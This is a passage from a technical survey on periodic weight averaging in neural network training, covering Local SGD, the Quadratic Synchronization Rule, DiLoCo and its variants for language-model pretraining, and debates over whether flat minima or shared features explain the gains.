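In *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (2023), Gu, Huang and colleagues explained most of the disagreement with a simpler experiment. They started Local SGD and ordinary SGD from the same weights, held the learning rate constant, and compared the two after the same number of epochs. This removed the effects of learning-rate drops and momentum.

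Local SGD generalised better when the learning rate was small, training was long and $H$ suited the learning rate. It did not need a pretrained starting point. From random weights, it did better at a learning rate of 0.32 after enough epochs, but at 3.2 it had trouble reducing the training loss and ended up worse. In some runs it was behind for the first few epochs, then took a lead that grew as training continued.

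At the learning rates that worked best for ordinary SGD, Local SGD raised test accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 with $H=750$ and by 0.3 points on ImageNet with $H=26$. Both runs started from partly trained networks. Gu and colleagues chose $H$ by test accuracy, so the gains are probably slightly too high.

The two values of $H$ produce very different schedules. The CIFAR-10 workers together processed 4,096 images per step, so an epoch took about 12 steps and 750 local steps covered about 61 epochs. The run lasted 250 epochs, so the workers averaged their weights about four times. The 61-epoch interval is close to DART's 40 or 50 epochs, and the schedule is not far from a single final merge after shared early training. On ImageNet, the workers averaged about 300 times in 50 epochs.

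These conditions conflict when the learning rate falls during a run of fixed length. Switching to Local SGD early means using it while the learning rate is still high, but switching late leaves little time for the benefit to build up. Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues had also kept $H$ constant through each drop in the learning rate. Gu and colleagues saw the advantage disappear in the same way, but found that it lasted if they increased $H$ after the learning rate fell. So the benefit isn't inherently short-lived, although switching later can still be best for a particular schedule.

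Fitting the training data less closely does not seem to fully explain why Local SGD generalises better. Gu and colleagues note that ordinary SGD with early stopping can have an even higher training loss than Post-local SGD, yet it still does worse on test data.

### How noise moves the weights towards flatter minima

Gu and colleagues' explanation applies once the training loss is small. They assume that the minima form a continuous valley floor, where the loss is constant but the steepness of the walls varies.

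The loss $\tfrac12(1+v^2)u^2$, with weights $u$ and $v$, has this shape. Every point with $u=0$ is a minimum, and the walls have curvature $h=1+v^2$, so the valley is flattest at $v=0$. The gradient for $v$ is $vu^2$, which is zero on the valley floor. But gradient noise keeps pushing $u$ away from 0, and gradient descent then moves $v$ towards 0. Noise across the valley therefore makes the weights drift along it towards the flattest part, at a speed proportional to the average of $u^2$.

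Local steps speed up this drift because each worker uses a batch $K$ times smaller, and so has noisier gradients. Let $V$ be the variance of $u$ when the workers average their gradients at every step. Averaging the weights brings each worker back to a variance of about $V$. The variance then grows again towards $KV$, and after $t$ steps it is

$$KV-(K-1)V e^{-2\eta h t}.$$

The average over a round of $H$ steps is

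$$V\,\big[1+(K-1)\,\psi(x)\big],\qquad \psi(x)=\frac{e^{-x}-1+x}{x},\qquad x=2\eta hH .$$

The factor in brackets is how much faster the weights drift than with averaged gradients. It depends on whether a round is long enough for the noise to build up again. With 16 workers, it takes these values:

| $x$ | $\psi(x)$ | Speed of drift relative to averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 1.7 |
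| 1 | 0.368 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 14.5 |

The limit for very long rounds is 16, the number of workers.

For a full network, Gu and colleagues describe the motion along the valley floor with a stochastic differential equation, an equation for a path with continuous random noise:

$$d\zeta=P_\zeta\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt B}\,\Sigma_\parallel^{1/2}\,dW-\tfrac{1}{2B}\nabla^3\mathcal L[\hat\Sigma]\,dt-\tfrac{K-1}{2B}\nabla^3\mathcal L[\hat\Psi]\,dt\Big).$$

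Here $\zeta$ is the point on the valley floor that noiseless training would reach from the current weights, $P_\zeta$ keeps the motion on the floor, and $B$ is the total batch size across all workers. The first term is a random walk driven by the gradient noise along the floor, $\Sigma_\parallel$. The second is the drift that ordinary SGD also has, where the third derivative $\nabla^3\mathcal L$ measures how the curvature changes with position. The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ describes the rest of the noise, scaled down in directions of high curvature.

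Local steps add the third term. The matrix $\hat\Psi$ is $\hat\Sigma$ with each entry multiplied by $\psi(x)$, where $x$ is now $\eta H$ times the sum of the curvatures in that entry's two directions.

Increasing $H$ strengthens the drift without changing the random walk, whereas a higher learning rate strengthens both, and the random walk can interfere with the drift. In one of Gu and colleagues' tests, ordinary SGD with a higher learning rate was still about two points less accurate than Local SGD.

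The equation also explains why training has to be long. The weights reach the valley in roughly $1/\eta$ steps, and Gu and colleagues proved that the two methods stay close over that time. The drift takes about $1/\eta^2$ steps to have an effect, so halving the learning rate quadruples the number of steps needed.

The proof requires a smooth loss, bounded gradients, a small learning rate, and minima that form a smooth, bounded surface with the loss curving upwards in every direction away from it. Weight decay and normalisation layers, both used in most image classifiers, violate these assumptions. Gu and colleagues think the analysis can be extended to such networks but haven't done so.

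The larger gap is that Gu and colleagues prove that local steps strengthen the drift, but only hypothesise that a stronger drift improves test accuracy. They believe this is true for standard networks on standard benchmarks, not in general, and researchers still debate whether flatter minima generalise better. In a test of a related hypothesis, that a weaker random walk also helps, accuracy rose with more workers at fixed $H$ and learning rate. But the larger groups also processed more images in the same number of steps, which could have raised accuracy by itself.

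### The Quadratic Synchronization Rule

A constant $H$ has less effect as the learning rate falls, because $x$ falls too. Suppose $x=1$ for 16 workers in some direction and the learning rate then drops tenfold. With the same $H$, $x$ falls to 0.1 and the drift factor falls from 6.5 to 1.7. If $H$ grows in proportion to $1/\eta$, the factor stays at 6.5. If $H$ grows in proportion to $1/\eta^2$, $x$ rises to 10 and the factor to 14.5.

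Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *A Quadratic Synchronization Rule for Distributed Deep Learning*, turned the last option into a schedule, known as QSR. At the start of each round, the workers set

$$H=\max\left\{H_{\text{base}},\ \left\lfloor\left(\frac{a}{\eta}\right)^2\right\rfloor\right\},$$

where $H_{\text{base}}$ is a minimum such as 2, 4 or 8 and $a$ is a constant that needs tuning, between 0.01 and 0.5 in their experiments. For example, with $a=0.2$ and a minimum of 4, the workers average every 4 steps until the learning rate falls below about 0.1. By the time it reaches 0.01, they average every 400 steps. The workers thus stay close while the learning rate is high and a long separation would hurt training. The researchers also tried $1/\eta^3$, but it was not consistently better.

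The main QSR experiments trained a ResNet-152 for 200 epochs and ViT-B, a vision transformer, for 300 epochs on ImageNet, with batches of 4,096 images across 16 GPUs. QSR was more accurate than gradient averaging by 0.7 points for the ResNet and 1.1 for the transformer, with less than a quarter of the communication. Its training loss was higher, so the gain came from better generalisation. On 64 GPUs, QSR cut the transformer's training time from 8.6 hours to 5.5.

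The next table gives validation accuracy in per cent for two further settings. In the first, the learning rate fell in steps. In the second, it followed a cosine curve and the batches had 16,384 images. The last column shows QSR's communication as a share of the communication required to average gradients.

| Setting and network | $H$ or $H_{\text{base}}$ | Averaged gradients | Constant $H$ | QSR | QSR communication |
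|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, ResNet-152 | 2 | 79.68 | 79.58 | 80.40 | 40.3% |
| Steps, ResNet-152 | 4 | 79.68 | 79.53 | 80.11 | 20.5% |
| Steps, ViT-B | 4 | 79.91 | 79.36 | 80.9 | 12.7% |
| Steps, ViT-B | 8 | 79.91 | 79.23 | 80.65 | 7.2% |
| Large batch, ResNet-152 | 2 | 79.20 | 78.67 | 79.27 | 42.8% |
| Large batch, ResNet-152 | 4 | 79.20 | 78.34 | 78.65 | 21.9% |
| Large batch, ViT-B | 4 | 78.52 | 77.83 | 79.36 | 16.1% |
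| Large batch, ViT-B | 8 | 78.52 | 77.62 | 78.26 | 9.8% |

Local SGD with a constant $H$ did worse than averaged gradients in every row, which agrees with Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues' results on the same dataset. QSR beat the constant schedule in every row and averaged gradients in six of the eight. The other two rows used large batches and the larger minimum interval, so perhaps the workers drifted too far apart early in training, when the learning rate is high.

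Gu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every baseline, which makes the comparison stronger than most in this literature. They also tuned $a$, a setting the baselines lack, and in at least one set of comparisons chose it by test accuracy. That favours QSR a little, but probably by less than a percentage point. QSR did not consistently improve accuracy for smaller models and shorter runs.

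### Tests since 2025

Several newer experiments measure speed more than generalisation. In *Pseudo-Asynchronous Local SGD* (2025), a ResNet-50 reached 75% accuracy on ImageNet about 18% faster than with averaged gradients, counted in training steps, and 6% faster than with DiLoCo, a version of Local SGD developed for language models. All three methods reached the target, which the paper contrasts with the losses in accuracy that Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues found. But reaching 75% doesn't show which method would have been most accurate after a full run.

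*Local Steps Speed Up Local GD for Heterogeneous Distributed Logistic Regression* (2025) includes a test on deep networks with 1,500 communication rounds. The final training loss fell steadily as the number of local steps per round rose from 1 to 8. With 16, training became less stable, though the loss was still lower than with 4 or fewer. Because the number of rounds was fixed, the runs with more local steps also used more compute.

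*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) uses the differences between workers to estimate the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature. On three small tasks, damping the weights' movement in those directions, or amplifying it in all the others, made the training loss fall faster. Too much amplification made training unstable. These results concern training loss only.

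Work on generalisation has mostly tried to control how far apart the workers are. Dimlioglu and Choromanska report that following each pull toward the mean with a push away from it generalises better than Local SGD, QSR and gradient averaging. *Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima* (2026) describes a decentralised method that also deliberately keeps workers apart, and reports better generalisation without extra gradient computations.

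Most of the evidence that local steps improve generalisation comes from image classifiers. Gu and colleagues note that the extra noise may matter less in language-model pretraining, which makes few passes over its data, and leave that case to future work.

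## Periodic averaging in language-model pretraining

The gains from periodic averaging in image classifiers may not carry over to language models, which mostly train on each text only once. As with running averages, a lower held-out loss in that setting probably reflects better optimisation, and better generalisation is easiest to detect when the training text repeats. Periodic averaging might also allow larger batches, which save time but don't necessarily improve the final model.

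### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted Local SGD to train language models on groups of machines with slow connections between them. Each group trains its own replica of the model, and each round has four steps:

1. Every replica starts from the shared weights $\theta$.
2. Each replica takes $H$ steps on its own data with an inner optimiser, usually AdamW.
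3. The replicas average how far they have moved, which gives $\Delta=\theta-\tfrac1K\sum_k\theta_k$ for $K$ replicas.
4. An outer optimiser treats $\Delta$ as a gradient and updates the shared weights.

The usual outer optimiser is SGD with Nesterov momentum. It keeps a running sum $b$ of past changes, with momentum $\mu$ and outer learning rate $\nu$:

$$b\leftarrow\mu b+\Delta,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\nu(\Delta+\mu b).$$

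With $\mu=0$ and $\nu=1$, the new shared weights are the mean of the replicas. This is Local SGD with AdamW as the workers' optimizer. With one replica and no momentum, DiLoCo becomes Lookahead.

Momentum can move the weights much further than plain averaging does. Suppose a weight starts a round at 1.5 and three replicas finish at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.7. Plain averaging moves it to 1.3. With the outer learning rate $\nu=0.7$ and momentum $\mu=0.9$ that Douillard and colleagues chose, the first round moves it to 1.234, beyond the mean. If the average change were 0.2 in the same direction every round, the outer step would grow towards 1.4, seven times the average change. A gain from DiLoCo therefore need not come from averaging.

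### Eight times the data

Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million weights on C4, a collection of web text, for 24,000 ordinary steps. They then continued for 64,000 steps with eight DiLoCo replicas that averaged every 500 steps. The table compares the result with ordinary training from the same starting point. Lower perplexity is better.

| Method | Compute and data | Training time | Perplexity |
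|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Batches eight times larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| Eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat the large-batch run but lost to the run that used the same compute for more steps, so its advantage was that it tolerated large batches better. It can use eight times the compute at once with less waste than the large-batch run, though it still uses data less efficiently than a long run. The comparison probably favours DiLoCo, because the researchers tuned the outer optimiser's settings but left the inner optimiser's unchanged. Going from 8 replicas to 64 lowered perplexity only from 15.08 to 14.95 when each replica read a random share of the data.

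### Equal tokens

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) removed the extra data by training every model on 20 tokens per weight and dividing each batch between DiLoCo's replicas. They trained the models from scratch on C4 and averaged the replicas every 30 steps. They tuned each method's batch size and learning rates for models up to 2.4 billion weights, and used the smaller models to predict good settings for the two largest. The table gives held-out loss.

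| Weights | Averaged gradients | DiLoCo, 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.482 | 3.508 | 3.554 | 3.621 |
| 90 million | 3.167 | 3.162 | 3.182 | 3.213 | 3.265 |
| 180 million | 2.950 | 2.943 | 2.957 | 2.981 | 3.019 |
| 335 million | 2.784 | 2.777 | 2.788 | 2.808 | 2.841 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | 2.645 | 2.657 | 2.673 | 2.698 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.451 | 2.464 | 2.472 | 2.493 |
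| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.317 | 2.323 | 2.332 | 2.351 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | 2.219 | 2.220 | 2.230 | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | 2.086 | 2.086 | 2.096 | – |

DiLoCo with one replica did better than averaging gradients at every model size, by 0.1% to 0.4%. With two replicas, it did worse for models of up to 1.3 billion weights and better from 2.4 billion. With four or eight replicas, it did worse at every size, although the deficit with eight shrank from 3.9% for the smallest model to 1.1% at 2.4 billion weights.

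DiLoCo's wins at 4 and 10 billion weights are less secure than the others. Charles and colleagues predicted its settings in two ways, and the table shows results from the one they recommend. With the other, DiLoCo still won with two replicas, but with one replica it did worse than averaged gradients, reaching losses of 2.229 at 4 billion weights and 2.103 at 10 billion. The runs with averaged gradients had only one set of predicted settings. The two-replica wins are also tiny, at most 0.007, so the steady improvement with model size is better evidence than any single win.

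DiLoCo's advantage was clearer with large batches. Once the batch exceeded its best size, loss rose quickly in ordinary training but much more slowly in DiLoCo. According to the study's fitted formulas, DiLoCo's best total batch for a model with 2.4 billion weights is about 1.7 times that of ordinary training when it uses one replica and 3.5 times when it uses eight. With a fixed number of tokens, larger batches mean fewer steps, so DiLoCo can finish sooner on enough machines, even with a fast network. However, this tolerance of large batches doesn't give a better model when each method uses its best batch size.

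Charles and colleagues also varied $H$ from 1 to 300. Averaging at every step ($H = 1$) gave the highest loss, which suggests that the outer momentum works best when applied only occasionally. Above $H = 1$, loss rose slowly with $H$, and more slowly for larger models. The results also held when they trained on 4 and 16 times as many tokens from a larger dataset, with one replica still slightly ahead of all the other methods.

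### The gain from a single replica

A single replica has no other replicas to average with, so its gain must come from the outer step. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested the parts of that step separately on a model with 178 million weights. Ordinary AdamW reached a held-out loss of 2.881. Adding an outer step without momentum, as in Lookahead, gave 2.887, and adding momentum to that step gave 2.869. The small gain therefore came from the momentum, as Kallusky also concluded.

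Theory suggests that an outer step can help optimisation even without momentum. Agarwala (2026), in *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers*, studied Lookahead on linear regression with many weights. Under mild conditions, a smaller inner learning rate combined with an outer rate above 1 eventually reduces the loss faster than SGD at its best learning rate, because two learning rates allow a better trade-off between progress and noise. This explanation does not rely on flat minima or regularisation.

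Agarwala also found that dividing a fixed total batch among more workers adds noise, because each worker's gradients are noisier and the noise compounds during the local steps. With $K$ workers, dividing the inner learning rate by $\sqrt K$ and multiplying the outer rate by $\sqrt K$ corrects for this. Charles and colleagues likewise found that DiLoCo with more replicas needed a higher outer rate.

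Kallusky argues that the outer momentum also improves generalisation, and tested this by keeping the number of training steps at 1,750 while drawing batches from ever smaller subsets of the text, so that the model saw the smallest subset ten times. The inner optimiser was Muon, which evens out the strength of an update's different directions. As repetition increased, training loss fell and held-out loss rose both with and without the outer step, but held-out loss rose more slowly with it. This is some evidence that the outer step improves generalisation itself, but it comes from one small benchmark, and the run had only one replica.

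### Why more replicas raise the loss

With SGD, averaging the workers' weights after every step is the same as averaging their gradients. That isn't true of Adam, which rescales each gradient before using it. A simpler optimiser that moves each weight by a fixed amount, using only the sign of its gradient, shows why. If two workers have gradients of 3 and −1 for the same weight, the mean gradient is 1 and the weight moves a full step. If each worker steps before the weights are averaged, they move in opposite directions and the average stays the same.

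Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* by averaging weights after every step, without outer momentum. They compared five optimisers on models with 178 million weights, using the same total batch size in all runs. The table gives held-out loss.

| Inner optimiser | Averaged gradients | 8 replicas | 64 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
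| AdamW | 2.880 | 2.932 | 3.157 |
| Muon | 2.858 | 2.979 | 3.417 |
| Shampoo | 2.842 | 2.899 | 3.097 |
| SOAP | 2.816 | 2.842 | 2.958 |
| SPlus | 2.853 | 2.837 | 2.912 |

Only SPlus with eight replicas improved on its own baseline. SPlus uses the signs of updates, so Belilovsky and colleagues suggest that averaging the replicas amounted to a majority vote. Its loss was still higher than that of ordinary training with SOAP.

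For AdamW with 64 replicas, taking 30 local steps instead of one, with outer momentum, raised the loss only from 3.157 to 3.208. Most of the rise in loss above the baseline therefore came from splitting the batch among many replicas, not from letting them drift apart. SOAP and SPlus did better, probably because they spread the noise in an update more evenly over all directions, so no direction remains very noisy after averaging. For a model with 512 million weights, trained with 96 replicas and 30 local steps, the loss was above each optimiser's baseline by 2.1% for SPlus, 4.4% for SOAP, 7.7% for Muon and 12% for AdamW.

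Part of Adam's problem is that its running average of squared gradients, which it uses to scale its steps, becomes noisier when each replica has a smaller batch. Belilovsky and colleagues lowered the loss by lengthening the window of that average as they added replicas.

### Merging rules in place of the mean

The change in a replica's weights during one DiLoCo round has the same form as the change from fine-tuning a model on one task, so Horoi and colleagues tested whether rules for merging fine-tuned models would work better than a plain mean. They trained the 178-million-weight model on 20 tokens per weight, using eight replicas, 30 local steps per round and no outer momentum.

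| Rule | How it combines the changes | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Averages them | 2.990 |
| TIES | Drops small changes and averages those that agree in sign | 2.997 |
| DARE | Drops changes at random and rescales the rest | 2.993 |
| TSV-M | Keeps each replica's main directions and reduces their overlap | 3.160 |
| Iso-C | Combines them, then makes all directions equally strong | 2.929 |
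| Iso-CTS | Does the same, but adds directions specific to single replicas | 2.986 |

TIES and DARE did best when they dropped as little as the tests allowed, which made them nearly the same as a plain mean. Iso-C was the only clear success, with a loss 2% lower. It reshapes the replicas' combined change rather than choosing between their individual changes, and most of the benefit came from weakening the strongest directions in that combined change.

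Horoi and colleagues then added Nesterov momentum to Iso-C to make IsoLoCo. It beat DiLoCo at every number of replicas from 1 to 128, with the gap growing from 0.9% to 5.8%. It also beat DiLoCo at 512 million and 1 billion weights. IsoLoCo beat averaged gradients with up to 4 replicas at 178 million weights and up to 16 at 512 million, but lost with more replicas.

These gains probably come from better optimisation. IsoLoCo improved the loss from 2.881 to 2.842 with a single replica, and it evens out the directions of an update, as Muon does. The gains also depend on the baseline, which used AdamW. In Belilovsky and colleagues' nearly identical set-up, ordinary training with SOAP reached 2.816, lower than any IsoLoCo result for that model size.

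### Large runs in 2026

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained models of up to 9 billion weights with eight replicas. The replicas run at their own pace and synchronise a different 24th of the weights at each step, so a hardware failure stops only one of them. The system averages the lengths and directions of the replicas' weight changes separately, presumably because a plain mean of changes in different directions is too short. For example, the mean of two equally long changes at right angles is 71% as long as each of them.

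The team's most detailed comparison used a model with 5 billion weights and a trillion training tokens. Without failures, the decoupled system averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for averaged gradients. Scores on single benchmarks differed by up to three points in either direction, so a small real difference could easily go unnoticed. The decoupled system had a clear advantage in hardware use. In a simulation of frequent failures across 1.2 million chips, it spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue on fewer chips.

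The largest run used a method much closer to plain averaging. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Participants averaged their weight changes every 30 steps, with an outer learning rate of 1 and no outer momentum. Each sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, in compressed form, and carried most of the remainder into the next round. When the loss levelled off late in the run, lowering the outer learning rate to 0.65 helped. At that rate, the shared weights moved only part of the way to the average, as in Lookahead.

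The finished model scored higher than K2 on three of seven benchmarks and lower on four. K2 has 65 billion weights and was trained in one data centre on 1.4 trillion tokens. Against Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, the model scored higher on two benchmarks and lower on five. The three models used different data and training recipes, so the scores can't isolate the effect of averaging. They show that periodic averaging can produce a competitive model at this size, but testing whether it improves a model would require a matching run with averaged gradients.

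## Explanations for the gain: flatter minima and shared features

Networks that exchange weights during training often end up more accurate than networks trained separately. Extra compute and noise reduction explain part of the gain, but exchanging weights may also have a more lasting effect. It may steer the networks towards flatter minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights change, or let them share useful features, the patterns in the input that their hidden units respond to.

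### A flat region around the average

Flatness was the original explanation for SWA's gains. Izmailov and colleagues trained a 164-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with SWA and with ordinary SGD, then plotted training loss and test error as they moved away from each solution in ten random directions. Both rose more slowly with distance from the SWA solution. The SGD solution had slightly lower training loss, but its test error was about 1.5 points higher.

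"Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization" argues that the loss on new data has much the same shape as the training loss but is slightly shifted. Suppose a network with one weight has zero training loss anywhere between −1 and 1, with steep walls on either side, and the test loss is the same curve moved 0.3 to the left. A run that stops at 0.9 has zero training loss, but it lies on the right wall of the test loss, which begins at 0.7. The centre of the region, at 0, has zero test loss whether the curve moves 0.3 to the left or to the right. In the paper's experiments, the training loss rose steeply close to the SGD solution on the line between it and the averaged solution, as it does near 0.9 in this example.

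Noise reduction on a parabola can't produce this result. A parabola has the same curvature everywhere, so averaging there lowers the training loss without finding a flatter region. Here the average had a slightly higher training loss and a lower test error. The plots cover two networks on one dataset, and flatness and accuracy improving together doesn't prove that one causes the other.

### Copies that attract each other

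The idea that interacting copies of a network find wide regions comes from statistical physics. Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, studied small networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Most solutions for such networks are isolated and very hard to find, but a few regions contain many solutions close together. To favour these regions, they scored each setting of the weights $w$ by its local entropy:

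$$\Phi(w)=\log\sum_{w'}e^{-\beta E(w')-\gamma d(w,w')} .$$

Here $E$ measures the training errors and $d$ the distance between two settings. The constant $\beta$ sets how much the errors count, and $\gamma$ sets how much distance counts. A setting scores well if many nearby settings have low training error.

The sum runs over every possible setting, so it is usually too large to compute. But suppose a search favours each setting in proportion to $e^{y\Phi(w)}$, where $y$ is a whole number. Raising the sum to the power $y$ is the same as multiplying $y$ copies of it together, which gives

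$$e^{y\Phi(w)}=\sum_{w^1,\dots,w^y}\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_{a=1}^{y}E(w^a)-\gamma\sum_{a=1}^{y}d(w,w^a)\Big).$$

The right-hand side describes $y$ copies of the network, each reducing its own errors while a pull keeps it near the common point $w$. Training copies with this pull therefore searches for dense regions. Elastic averaging has almost the same form.

Baldassi and colleagues found that when a random search used three attracted copies of a single-layer network, the number of steps it needed grew polynomially with the size of the network, rather than exponentially as with independent copies. When they trained a two-layer network by gradient descent, seven attracted copies could learn almost 0.6 patterns per weight, compared with 0.3 without attraction. But the patterns and their labels were random, so these tests measured memorisation, not generalisation. Baldassi and colleagues thought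 the same mechanism might explain the success of elastic averaging in deep networks, but noted that momentum and other details of that method made the mechanism's effect hard to isolate.

For ordinary weights, the sum becomes an average over a Gaussian cloud of variance $s$ around $w$. For example, a loss with a single weight might have two valleys far apart, a sharp one with minimum loss 0 and curvature 100, and a wide one with minimum loss 0.5 and curvature 1. At the bottom of a valley with loss $L_0$ and curvature $h$, the smoothed loss is $L_0+\tfrac12\log(1+sh)$. With $s=1$, the wide valley has the lower smoothed loss, 0.85 against 2.31. With $s=0.001$, the sharp valley does, 0.05 against 0.50. A search should therefore start with a large cloud, which corresponds to a weak pull, and shrink it after reaching a wide region.

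*Parle* (Chaudhari, Baldassi and colleagues, 2017) trains several copies of a network on this principle. Each copy takes 25 steps while tethered to its starting point, then moves towards the running average of those steps and the mean of all copies. Both pulls strengthen during training until the copies collapse into one network. The table compares Parle with the two methods it combines. Entropy-SGD takes the tethered steps with only one copy, and elastic averaging pulls the copies towards their mean without the tethered steps. Figures are percentage errors, and Parle and elastic averaging used three copies on CIFAR.

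| Dataset and network | SGD | Entropy-SGD | Elastic averaging | Parle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 4.29 | 4.23 | 4.38 | 3.24 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 18.85 | 19.05 | 21.36 | 17.64 |
| CIFAR-10, All-CNN | 6.15 | – | 5.76 | 5.18 |
| House numbers (SVHN), WideResNet | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.68 |

Extra compute does not explain Parle's gains on CIFAR with the WideResNet. Parle took 400 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 325 on CIFAR-100, while SGD took 355 minutes on each with the same three GPUs. However, the CIFAR-10 baseline was weak, since the network's designers had reported a lower error of 3.89%, and several of the figures come from single runs. Attraction alone did worse than SGD on both WideResNet CIFAR tasks, which weakens the case that attraction produces the gains. Using eight copies instead of three also gave a higher final error.

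Parle ended with a much higher training error than SGD. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that Parle had settled in flat minima with higher loss. But a network that fits its training data less closely can generalise better for other reasons, as happens with early stopping.

Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues (2020), in *Entropic gradient descent algorithms and wide flat minima*, trained attracted copies of ResNets and EfficientNets. They measured flatness by local entropy and by how much the training error rises when random noise disturbs the weights. They reported flatter minima and lower test error with the same amount of computation, and a significant effect with as few as three copies.

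Their pull grows 10,000-fold relative to the gradient during training, whereas PAPA keeps this ratio constant so that the networks stay different until the final merge. Both methods reportedly improve generalisation, so the copies don't need to collapse into one valley to produce the gain. In a much simpler problem, separating two clusters of points, *Wide flat minima and optimal generalization in classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (2020) found that the centre of several copies generalised best when the copies were far apart. According to the paper, this result is unlikely to carry over unchanged to deep networks.

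### Objections to flatness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that sharpness depends on which weights a network uses to represent its function. Take a network that outputs $a\max(0,bx)$ and one training example, $x=1$ with the correct answer 1. With $a=b=1$ the loss is zero and its greatest curvature is $a^2+b^2=2$. With $a=0.1$ and $b=10$ the network computes the same function, but the greatest curvature is about 100. Similar rescaling can move any rectifier network to a much sharper minimum without changing its predictions, so flatness, measured in the usual way, cannot by itself explain generalisation.

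Despite this objection, flatter solutions might still generalise better among those that ordinary training reaches, and a measure unaffected by such rescaling might show it. Pittorino and colleagues cite a large 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues, in which the rise in training error under noise was among the best predictors of generalisation.

Later evidence is less favourable to the flat-minima explanation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested sharpness measures that do not change when the weights are rescaled, using image classifiers trained from scratch and fine-tuned image and language models. These measures did not reliably predict test performance. In several cases, sharper minima did consistently better on test data from a different distribution than the training data.

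Methods that seek flat minima also help more on some tasks than others. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) compared SWA with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) on 42 image, text and graph tasks. Averaging the weights of a SAM run gave the flattest minima. SAM did better on most language tasks and SWA on most graph tasks, and the benefit depended on both the dataset and the network. If flatness were the main cause of the gains, the same method should tend to do best across tasks.

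The evidence is consistent with flatness playing a smaller role. Averaging may move a network away from a steep rise in the loss along the few directions where the training and test losses differ most, and a general measure of flatness may not capture this. The drift theory of Local SGD also assumes, without proof, that flatter regions generalise better.

### How alike the networks become

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues prefer the other explanation. They suggest that averaging mixes features, so each network gains some that only the others had learned. To look for evidence of this, they compared the hidden layers of five ResNet-18s at the end of training on CIFAR-100, after matching the networks' units and rescaling their signals. The table shows the cosine similarity between the features of two networks, where 100% means they respond in exactly the same proportions.

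| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | 48% | 49% | 37% | 31% |
| PAPA | 98% | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| PAPA-2 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| PAPA-all | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The networks that exchanged weights clearly shared most of their features, even though the PAPA-all and PAPA-2 networks had trained apart for the last five epochs. But this similarity is not evidence of where the features came from, because any method that holds networks close together will make them alike, even one that forces them all to adopt the features of a single member. More similarity also does not mean better results, since PAPA's networks were the least alike of the three populations and usually gave the best merged model.

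A better test would show that networks learn different things and that their average retains what each has learned. Jain and colleagues provide evidence for the first point. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with different augmentations and tested each on altered test images. The network trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another, scored 77.35% on CutMix test images but only 61.23% on images altered by AutoAugment, a mixture of colour and shape changes. The network trained with AutoAugment scored 60.97% on the CutMix images and 73.91% on the AutoAugment images. On unaltered images, an ensemble of these two networks and a third, trained with another augmentation, reached 83.61%, compared with 80.54% for the best of the three.

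The second half depends on the weight average behaving like an ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues showed when it does. Let $\bar w$ be the average of the weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ and let $\Delta_i=w_i-\bar w$. For small differences, each network's output is approximately

$$f(w_i)\approx f(\bar w)+\nabla f(\bar w)\cdot\Delta_i .$$

The differences $\Delta_i$ add up to zero, so averaging the outputs gives $f(\bar w)$, with an error proportional to the squared distance between the networks. In their experiment, consecutive snapshots agreed on at most 87.33% of test images, while the averaged network agreed with the ensemble of snapshots on 95.26%. So a weight average can combine what different networks have learned, as long as they stay close together. However, those snapshots came from a single run, and a population that PAPA holds close together has less to combine.

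### The jump after each replacement

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also found that test accuracy rose by about 10 points immediately when PAPA-all or PAPA-2 replaced the networks with averages. With PAPA-all, accuracy then fell sharply within the first few training steps and recovered slowly until the next replacement. They interpret the jump as the benefit of mixing features.

Noise reduction alone would produce the same jump and would also explain why it fades. In the one-weight example, most of the noise returns within ten steps of a restart, and PAPA-all's networks train for thousands of steps between replacements. A feature that a network had learned should last longer.

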